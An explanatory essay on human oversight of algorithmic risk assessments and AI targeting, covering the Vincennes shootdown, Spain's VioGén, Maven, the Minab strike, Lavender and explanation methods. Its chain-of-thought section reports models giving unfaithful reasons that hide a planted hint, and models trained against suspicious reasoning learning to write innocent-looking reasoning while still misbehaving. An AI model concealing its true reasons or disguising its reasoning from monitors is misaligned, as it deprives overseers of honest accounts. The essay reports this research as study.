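Rejecting a system's correct information can be as deadly as accepting its mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code.

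The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used, and some of the ship's crew identified it as a possible F-14 fighter. As it came closer, they told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. He had less than four minutes to decide.

The navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit that expectation.

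The crew of the Vincennes misread or overlooked Aegis's data, but nobody seems to have considered the data and deliberately overruled them, so the case isn't a pure example of algorithm aversion. The equipment made these errors easier, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The case still shows why a general instruction to be more sceptical of computers would be a poor safeguard. The crew needed to be more sceptical of their own first impression, much like the Australian trainees who were sure that a camera was a rifle.

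Horowitz and Kahn mention an opposite case from 2003, when failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The organisation had routinely favoured the automatic settings. People might have saved lives by taking an extra minute to question the system, whereas a crew member on the Vincennes could have saved lives by trusting the recorded altitude.

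### Police and domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers, and the software scores her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The police then choose protection measures to match the score. For the lowest scores, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time.

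VioGén's formula is simple by current standards. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has led work on VioGén since its early stages, told AlgorithmWatch for its *Automating Society Report 2020* that the formula gives more weight to answers that research has linked to repeat offences. He did not disclose the exact formula. VioGén is still a good test of human review, because an officer can change the software's recommendation. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers can raise the score when they believe the danger is greater.

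People rarely catch the system's mistakes. A 2014 study found that police officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm auditors Eticas, gives the same figure and concludes that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

Because officers agreed with 95% of the system's scores, they could have corrected errors in at most 5% of cases, even if every change they made was an improvement. If the system gave the wrong level of risk in 15% of cases, at least two-thirds of those errors got past the officers. If it was wrong in only 4% of cases, they could in principle have caught every error. The 95% figure doesn't show that officers were wrong to agree, since they should usually agree with a good system.

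The true error rate is therefore essential, and outsiders don't know it. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the Spanish ministry a free, confidential audit from the inside. Officials welcomed the idea but did nothing, so in 2021 Eticas began reverse engineering the system from the outside. *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times article carried by The Star in Malaysia, found that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

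Even with full access, an auditor would find it hard to tell which scores were wrong. A woman who is attacked after scoring low may have been at low risk but unlucky, and one who stays safe after scoring high may have been safe because she received protection. The auditor could compare large groups, for instance by checking whether women with low scores are attacked less often than women with higher ones, but the protection measures would still distort the comparison.

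Officers also influence the score by entering the answers it is based on. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger might record an ambiguous answer in the more serious way, and the software would then produce the score he wanted. This wouldn't count as changing the score, so officers would have more control than the 95% figure reflects, but no one could see them using it.

The women themselves could catch some mistakes. A woman who knows she scored low could explain what the questions missed. But Eticas reports that only 35% of women know their score, and the victims the New York Times interviewed rarely knew an algorithm had played a part in their cases.

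The 95% figure is more than a decade old, and officers may treat the scores differently today. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reports that the government has announced significant changes to the programme after scrutiny of its effectiveness.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably how often the system was wrong. About half of the AI's advice was wrong in the aircraft experiments and the Australian one, and real agencies would not knowingly buy such a system. The Australian trainees noticed mistakes quickly and stopped trusting the labels. An officer has little reason to stop trusting software that is nearly always right, or whose mistakes he never hears about. Experiments with very unreliable advice are therefore likely to understate automation bias in daily work.

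Researchers have a practical reason for using so many errors. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a participant who judges ten aircraft will most likely see no errors. All 236 cadets together, with ten rounds each, would have seen only about 24 errors. To study how one person handles ten errors, researchers would have to give her around 1,000 cases, which would leave her tired and bored. Such a long session would be more realistic, but few people volunteer for one.

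It also matters whether the reviewer can check the advice. The cadets had a guide to the aircraft, and the Australian trainees could see the stranger. An officer using VioGén has to judge what a violent man will do in the coming weeks, which he can't look up. He can talk to the woman and use his experience, but if he disagrees with the score, he can only replace it with his own prediction. This difference fits Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias appears when advice is hard to verify.

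High stakes made the Israeli participants more cautious about AI, but whether they have that effect depends on which choice feels safe. In the strike experiment, an officer with doubts could withhold approval, and nobody would die as a result. The officer on the Vincennes believed that waiting could kill his own crew. With VioGén, accepting a low score takes no effort, while raising it commits the police to more work. The stakes may be as high as in any military case, but they fall on the woman at risk and become visible only later.

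Time pressure probably pushes people towards what they already believe or what their organisation treats as normal. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack. In a police station with a long list of cases, accepting the score may be normal. The experiments offer little direct evidence on this. Horowitz and Kahn gave people less time in some rounds, but they also hid more of the aircraft in harder rounds, so their results don't isolate the effect of time.

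The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they compare people who chose a military career with people who didn't, which is much weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide. Nobody has yet randomly assigned half of a group of cadets or officers to a course on the weaknesses of AI and tested some months later which half catches more errors.

Daily routine might be harder to reproduce in an experiment than any of these. Participants know that their judgment is being studied, and they finish in under an hour. An officer may have approved thousands of assessments, know what her supervisor thinks of people who overrule the system, and have 30 more cases to finish that day. Kahn and colleagues note that an organisation could also instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. An officer who followed that instruction would let errors through even if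 she had no bias of her own.

### What researchers have not measured

None of these studies measured how often working security staff catch a real system's rare mistakes. That would require a large sample of assessments, an independent way to establish which ones were wrong, and a record of what the reviewer did with each. The VioGén figure provides only the record of what reviewers did. The experiments provide all three, but they used invented cases, frequent errors and participants who had used the system for less than an hour.

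The aircraft experiments also did not cover threats that the system fails to flag. Participants always answered first and then received advice, so they could never overlook an aircraft because the AI had not flagged it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In border screening or computer network monitoring, the system usually flags nothing.

Giving an answer before seeing the advice may also have protected the participants, since people who have committed to a view have a reason to defend it. In most security work, the score or flag arrives first and is the reason the officer looks at the case. An experiment that assigned some officers to judge a case before seeing the score and others to judge it after would show how much the order matters.

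Agencies could collect better data by planting errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a way to reward careful checking. Airports already test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. A police force could mix old cases with known outcomes, some with deliberately wrong scores, into an officer's normal work. It would have to ensure that no test case led to a real arrest or a real withdrawal of protection. After a few months it would know roughly what share of wrong scores its officers catch, whether they do worse at the end of a shift, and whether the share falls the longer they use the system.

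## Can a person still control decisions made at machine speed?

Suppose an agency has ten reviewers who each spend five hours a day checking alerts, a total of 3,000 minutes. If the system produces 300 alerts a day, they can spend ten minutes on each. At 3,000 alerts they have one minute for each, and at 9,000 they have 20 seconds. Ten minutes gives a reviewer time to open the original records and phone a colleague, but one minute is only enough to read the software's summary.

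Checking can weaken in this way without anyone deciding to weaken it. Slow analysis used to limit how many cases reached reviewers. Faster software removes that limit, and few agencies will hire ten times as many reviewers to match. If the ten reviewers insisted on ten minutes per alert, 3,000 alerts would keep them busy for ten days, and another 3,000 would arrive the next morning.

### What the system shows first

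Agencies can manage such a queue by having software rank the alerts. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 alerts are real threats, and the software puts 27 of them in the top 300. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of real threats when she spends ten minutes on each alert and 40% when she spends one. If the team gives ten minutes to each of the top 300 alerts, it catches about 24 threats. If it gives one minute to every alert, it catches 12. Ranking doubles the number of threats caught, but whoever designed it has in effect closed the other 2,700 cases, including three real threats, without anyone looking at them.

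*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this trap from automation bias, in which a commander at least sees the alternatives to the target the system prefers. In the triage trap he sees only that target, so telling him to be sceptical won't help much, because he has nothing to compare it with. Talbert, a US Army reserve officer and data scientist, wants military doctrine to require systems to show alternatives and uncertainty, even when this takes more time.

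He gives an example from a training exercise in which an AI system searched a hotel's camera feeds for someone on the opposing team. The person left by a side exit, lightly disguised and with their head lowered, and the software ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that the person had gone. In this one anecdote, the analyst would have had no reason to look without the second sensor.

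### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System shows how much software can speed up military targeting. Staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine separate systems, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon's Maven project, recalled that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The Maven software, built by Palantir, combines this work in one system. A user can select a possible target on a map, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

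Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. A cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, with one person examining each target, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

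The finding concerns efficiency, and the corps's commander also judged the developers' progress by efficiency. In the exercises, units fired at practice targets, so the results can't show how often such a small cell in a real war would notice that a military site had become a school. The corps also used much of its gain to reduce staff. If 1% of the people produce the same output in the same time, each target gets about 1% as much human working time as before. Much of the lost time was probably spent gathering data, but a large staff also gives more people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

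On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, and experts cited by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ say it was roughly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

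Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement at the start of its case for using such tools more widely. Both of his claims could be true even if a person spent only a few seconds on each decision. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

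### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that US forces had hit the school. Torpey (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

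US databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 new walls and entrances appear to have separated the school from the neighbouring base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it is unclear why. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the assault left less time for extra checks. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

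Other insiders blamed people instead. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and people familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can search far more material. These accounts are compatible, since people left a wrong record in the database for years and other people, working quickly, then relied on software that did not correct it.

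Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform. If that is right, some officials had a reason to stop and went ahead anyway, which is a failure of command more than excessive trust in software. The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it had still not released them as of 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

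Someone could have caught the error at several stages of targeting. *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (Defense One, 2026) describes a process in which intelligence staff build a database of targets, a specialist matches them with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the list into orders. US policy also requires humans to select every target. But if everyone relies on the same database entry, the later approvals add little to the first. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate the targets.

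Yet the attack on this site did not have to happen at machine speed. Albergotti's sources say it would have been a deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance, probably from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. Ten people working five hours a day could review 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each in about seven days, while one person would need about 67. Twenty minutes would probably have been enough to find the school, because it had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

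### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. One officer said he spent that long on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the investigation, the main purpose of the check was to confirm that the target was a man.

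The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender does give a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, and that senior officers had argued about whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) list Lavender among the military decision-support systems that journalists and researchers have documented, while Talbert calls the reporting on it "politically contested".

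The later reporting makes it hard to accept that Lavender is only a database, but it doesn't confirm the 20 seconds. That figure is one officer's description of his own work and can't be treated as an average. The military's description of its rule and the officer's account could both be accurate, since people under pressure don't always follow rules. Records of when each officer opened and approved each file, if they exist, could settle the matter, but none are public.

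Very short reviews are plausible because Lavender's reported list is so long. The ten reviewers in the opening example could review all 37,000 people on it in about four days at 20 seconds each, but would need about 123 days at ten minutes each. To finish in weeks, an army would need either many more reviewers or very short reviews.

### The case for acting without approval

In cyber defence, waiting for a person can give the attacker the advantage. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, cites a tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. AI tools can now both find a flaw and write the repair, but the repair has to wait for a human reviewer.

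The article also argues that an approver who can't check the AI's work slows the process without adding judgment. In its example, which doesn't involve AI, Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, it hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. They added delay and gave the government someone to name as responsible, but they could not have stopped a harmful change they failed to recognise.

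The figures on attack times don't by themselves rule out a ten-minute review, since even a day is much longer. The larger danger is a ten-day queue, which more reviewers or better ranking could shorten. But an intruder already inside a network can spread in minutes, so even a prompt review may come too late.

A simple calculation shows when acting at once is better. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are real, *L* the harm that waiting causes when an alert is real, *C* the harm of acting on a false alert, and *d* the share of false alerts that a reviewer would stop. If the reviewer approves all the real ones, acting at once is better when

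*qL* > (1 − *q*)*dC*.

Suppose a company must decide whether its software can disconnect a possibly infected laptop without waiting for a reviewer. One alert in ten is real, and waiting costs $10,000 when it is. A wrong disconnection costs $100 in lost work, and a reviewer would prevent 80% of these. Acting at once therefore saves an average of $1,000 per alert and costs an average of $72 in mistakes a reviewer would have prevented, so the software should act without waiting.

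For a purely nominal approver, *d* is zero, so waiting for her is never worthwhile. But the formula compares only two ways of running the same system. The agency could also give its reviewers enough time to raise *d*, or use the system for fewer decisions. The Cipher Brief article accepts this, and says that an agency should either make the human role genuine or admit that the system is acting autonomously and design its controls for that.

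Militaries have long accepted automatic action in some kinds of defence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems of the 1980s could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched on that mode. Talbert agrees that some safeguards must relax when survival depends on acting within seconds. Militaries usually have more time to decide whether to strike a building on a target list. O'Connor reports that by July Cooper had told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of Iranian targets, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

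### Spending the saved time on judgment

Faster analysis could instead give people more time to think. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. Machine learning makes prediction easier, meaning the inference of something unknown from data, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. Someone must still judge whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to people nearby. As prediction gets easier, organisations use it more, so they need more of the good data and clear judgment that make it useful.

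In a version of the argument for Brookings, a Washington think tank, they accept that machines may replace human decision-makers where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but they consider such situations rare in war. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a case that seems to meet both conditions. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps her hands off the control stick, because manual correction makes a crash more likely. She watches the launch and remains responsible, but the computer flies the aircraft. Each launch is much like the last and everyone can see whether it worked, neither of which is true of decisions about whom to bomb.

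Kahn also suggests that AI could let people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack is lawful. By Cukor's estimate, analysts spend three per cent of their time on analysis, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. If software cut data gathering to half the day, they would have four hours, nearly 17 times as much. A unit could use that time to think longer about each target, but if it took on 17 times as many targets, each would get only the same attention as before.

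Goldfarb and Lindsay give organisations a good reason to invest in judgment, but an organisation can ignore it. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon was speeding up its targeting while its civilian-harm teams lost about 90% of their staff. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the US military introduced early AI targeting there, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The rise could have other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

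### Reversible and irreversible actions

The Cipher Brief article proposes treating actions differently according to whether they are reversible, whether their effects stay contained and how far they reach. Talbert similarly wants to protect human judgment where consequences are irreversible and let other steps run at machine speed. This would ease the workload problem. If 2,900 of the 3,000 daily alerts called only for reversible actions, the ten reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of the other 100.

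Disconnecting one laptop is an easy case, because a technician can reconnect it in moments. Disconnecting 5,000 laptops at once could shut down the whole organisation, although each disconnection is just as reversible. An agency could let the software isolate a few machines and require a person's approval to isolate more. An attacker who learns what triggers the response might also set it off deliberately.

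Cutting power to a hospital's network is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. Staff might restore the power in minutes, but a patient could die while doctors have no access to records or monitors. Waiting can also lead to deaths, because an attack that spreads could disable the same equipment for weeks.

Suppose a wrong shutdown does $1 million of harm, waiting during a real attack does $5 million, and a reviewer would again stop 80% of the wrong shutdowns. If 10% of alerts are real, waiting is better, because acting at once saves an average of $500,000 per alert but costs $720,000 in shutdowns the reviewer would have stopped. If 20% are real, acting at once is better, because it saves $1 million and costs $640,000. The decision therefore depends on the estimated share of alerts that are real, which is unreliable for rare attacks, and on putting a price on patients' lives. Disconnecting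 only the affected part of the network may avoid the choice.

A missile strike is irreversible, but many of the steps leading to it can be reversed. Staff can remove a building from a target list at any time before launch. In Minab they had years to correct the record. If an agency automates every reversible step, the person who approves the strike receives a target that software has already selected, ranked and matched with a weapon. A minimum decision time would give her longer to review it, but it wouldn't show her the analyst's 2019 note. Someone also needs to have checked the records on which the strike depends.

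Somebody also has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will call the help desk, but a traveller wrongly marked as high-risk may never find out, so a label that an official could delete in seconds may stay for years. If officers search her each time she crosses the border, deleting the label won't undo those searches.

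## What can an explanation of a risk assessment show?

If software wrongly marks a traveller as high-risk, she can do little about it until somebody finds out why. An officer might be able to read the rule she matched, or see how many points each fact about her added to her score. The software might show what would have prevented the flag, or a language model might write a paragraph of reasons. Each kind of explanation reveals some errors but not others.

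### Rules that people can read

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example from American criminal justice. The model predicts that police will arrest a defendant again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone can apply these rules in seconds and see which one led to the prediction.

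People can also see what they dislike about the rules. The first rule treats young men differently from young women, and a judge can ask whether that is acceptable. But nobody can tell from the rules whether a clerk has entered someone else's offences in the defendant's record, or whether arrests reflect how much crime people commit or how heavily police patrol their streets. A longer list is also less useful, because although anyone could read 2,000 rules one at a time, few people could predict the result for a new case.

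### Dividing a score between features

Many models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow. Attribution methods calculate how much each input, or feature, contributed to a particular score. The standard approach uses Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the gains from cooperation among a group's members.

Suppose a model gives a traveller a score of 10 if she has neither of two features, a last-minute booking and an unusual route. The booking alone raises the score to 30, the route alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 70. To divide the 60 extra points between the features, the software adds the features in each possible order and averages the points each one contributes.

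| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 | 40 |
| B first, then A | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The late booking therefore receives 35 points and the route 25, and with the base score of 10 they add up to 70. For *d* features, the general formula is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *v*(*S*) is the score with only the features in the set *S*, and the sum covers every set that leaves out feature *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the answer.

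The result shows a reviewer where to look first. If she finds that the airline changed the booking date, she has good reason to doubt the score. But the two numbers don't show how the features work together. Separately, the features add 20 and 10 points, and the other 30 are added only when a traveller has both. Suppose the reviewer learns that the traveller took the unusual route to visit her mother, and decides to ignore it. Subtracting 25 from 70 gives 45, but the model would give the same traveller only 30 without the unusual route. If the agency flags everyone who scores 40 or more, the reviewer would wrongly keep the flag.

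The numbers also depend on whom the software compares the traveller with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studies eight versions of the method that differ in what they put in place of a missing feature. If the software compared the traveller in the example with other people who booked late, the base score would be 30, the late booking would receive no points and the route would receive 40. The officer would then see a different main reason, even though the traveller, the model and the score are the same.

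Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. In Minab, software could have correctly attributed the recommendation to strike the school to a database entry that listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the entry would still have been wrong. An attribution also doesn't show that a feature has any causal link to crime. If officers mainly searched people on one route, they would have found most of their smugglers there, and a model trained on those searches would add points for the route. An attribution doesn't settle whether the agency may lawfully use the feature, either. If nearly everyone on the route comes from one country, the chart could show zero points for nationality even though adding points for the route has nearly the same effect as adding them for nationality.

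### What would have prevented the flag

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "without this booking pattern, no flag". The traveller in the example would have scored 30 without the unusual route and 20 without the late booking, so either change would have kept her below 40. If the software shows only the booking, the reviewer may conclude that the route didn't matter. A model with hundreds of features can produce thousands of such explanations, so the developer has to choose which to show. The smallest change may not help anybody, for instance if the traveller would have avoided the flag by being two years older.

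Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed such explanations in 2017, stressed that an organisation can give them without disclosing how its model works. They are also easy to verify, because a reviewer with access to the model can change the input and run it again. However, they describe the model and not the actual risk. The traveller would not have been flagged if she had booked earlier, but booking earlier would not have made her any less likely to be carrying drugs.

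### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can read a whole file and explain its assessment in ordinary sentences. Many models first write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then give an answer with a shorter explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines such text as faithful if it identifies all the factors that were causally important to the answer and correctly describes how they led to it.

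Researchers often use planted hints to test whether a model's explanation is faithful. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then look at the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since the hint changed the answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers found from its internal computations that it had started from the hint and produced steps to fit.

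In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 40% and 90% of cases, and larger models were not reliably better. Models acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was presented as a professor's opinion and only 36% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Security files contain many opinions and earlier assessments, such as a senior officer's suspicion or last year's risk score. A model might follow one of these and give other reasons for its conclusion.

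The final answers were less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 88% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the answers. The models may have kept their answers short because the instructions only asked them to choose an option. Still, an agency that saves only the final explanation could lose the most useful part of the record.

These percentages depend on the method. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Two ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates of 70% and 83%.

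An explanation can also be incomplete and still useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict their behaviour. They asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, then had other models predict each one's answer for a similar patient, with and without its explanation. They measured the gain as

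(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would remove a quarter of them. The model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also helped human observers, although the study used older models.

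However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An officer reading the first explanation would not have suspected that sex played a part. This was not the general pattern. In the income prediction task, for instance, sex, race and age were no more likely than other features to be behind a misleading explanation.

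*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and other research showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may need written reasoning for a complicated fraud investigation but not for a quick judgment about one traveller. Training can also make the reasoning less faithful. Barez and colleagues describe models whose developers penalised them for suspicious-looking reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. An agency that trained a model to write reports its officers accept could similarly end up with reports that are more persuasive but no more faithful.

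People also invent reasons after the fact, and an officer's explanation of a hunch may be no more faithful than a model's explanation of its assessment. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can cross-examine people and compare their accounts with documents. Agencies can test a model's explanation in a similar way by removing the senior officer's note from the file, or changing the traveller's nationality, and running the assessment again. If the result changes and the original reasons didn't mention the altered detail, those reasons were incomplete.

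### Which explanations help people decide?

An explanation should make a reviewer more likely to accept correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Experiments often find the first effect without the second. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 70% to 75%. The share who overruled wrong advice went from 40% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra detail that made soldiers in *Black Box Warfare* more willing to use AI-generated intelligence may have had the same one-sided effect.

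In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a format that did better. People recruited online judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. The researchers focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. The assistant was right on about 60% of these, compared with 69% for people working without it.

Some participants saw only the assistant's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, not its verdict. When the verdict was right, they judged 79% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64%, compared with 62%, so the evidence did no harm.

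Other participants saw the assistant's reasoning and its verdict. They judged 86% of the sentences correctly when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect, while showing the verdict alone did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount. People seem to have relied on the assistant too much when reasoning or a confidence score made its verdict more convincing.

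The benefit didn't last. Participants improved at the task with practice, and in a later round the evidence no longer increased their accuracy, while showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered it. An agency that tests a display on new recruits might therefore choose one that is wrong for experienced staff.

People also look at evidence less when they are given an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to rely on an AI's fact-checks. Participants could open the documents behind each fact-check, and in every version of the experiment they rated these documents as the most useful information. But those who received written explanations used the documents less, and turned to them mainly when the explanation seemed weak.

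An explanation can also show alternatives, as Talbert wants military systems to do. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people an AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on hard questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, people's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, which could have been chance.

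Withholding the system's verdict is harder in security work than in fact-checking, because a case usually reaches the officer through an alert. An agency could partly solve this by mixing in some unflagged cases and showing the records for all of them without scores. This would take more staff time, but officers could no longer assume that the system had flagged every case they saw.

### Tests in fraud and cybersecurity work

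Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Shapley explanations with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Together, the participants reviewed 3,735 cases, seeing a risk score with or without a chart of the features behind it. None of the eight versions of the method made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations made the participants more confident. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

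*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports more encouraging figures from cybersecurity. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students sorted simulated alerts with the help of AI recommendations. They were right 65% of the time when they saw a bar showing the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale and 78% with a counterfactual. A confidence bar with an optional rationale gave 82%, but the difference from the counterfactual was not statistically significant. Some novices accepted the written rationales uncritically.

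Everyone in this study received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show that any explanation was better than none. Each person judged only four alerts in each format, for a total of 96 judgments per format, so the gap between 78% and 82% amounts to about four judgments. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written rationales. For the ten reviewers in the earlier example, with 3,000 alerts a day, that would take up nearly four of their 50 working hours.

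Other tests in this field are even weaker. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) used Shapley values to explain warnings of network intrusions, but it relied on what 15 participants said about the system and did not measure whether they trusted it at the right times. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how different signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions.

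*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI system, used in a working security centre, that comes closer to showing evidence. It gathers records from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst decides what to do. Two researchers used it during their own shifts before experienced analysts tried it for four months. Collecting the records saves the analyst repetitive work and lets her check them herself. The draft report is riskier because it could give her a complete account before she has looked at the records.

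### What different people need to know

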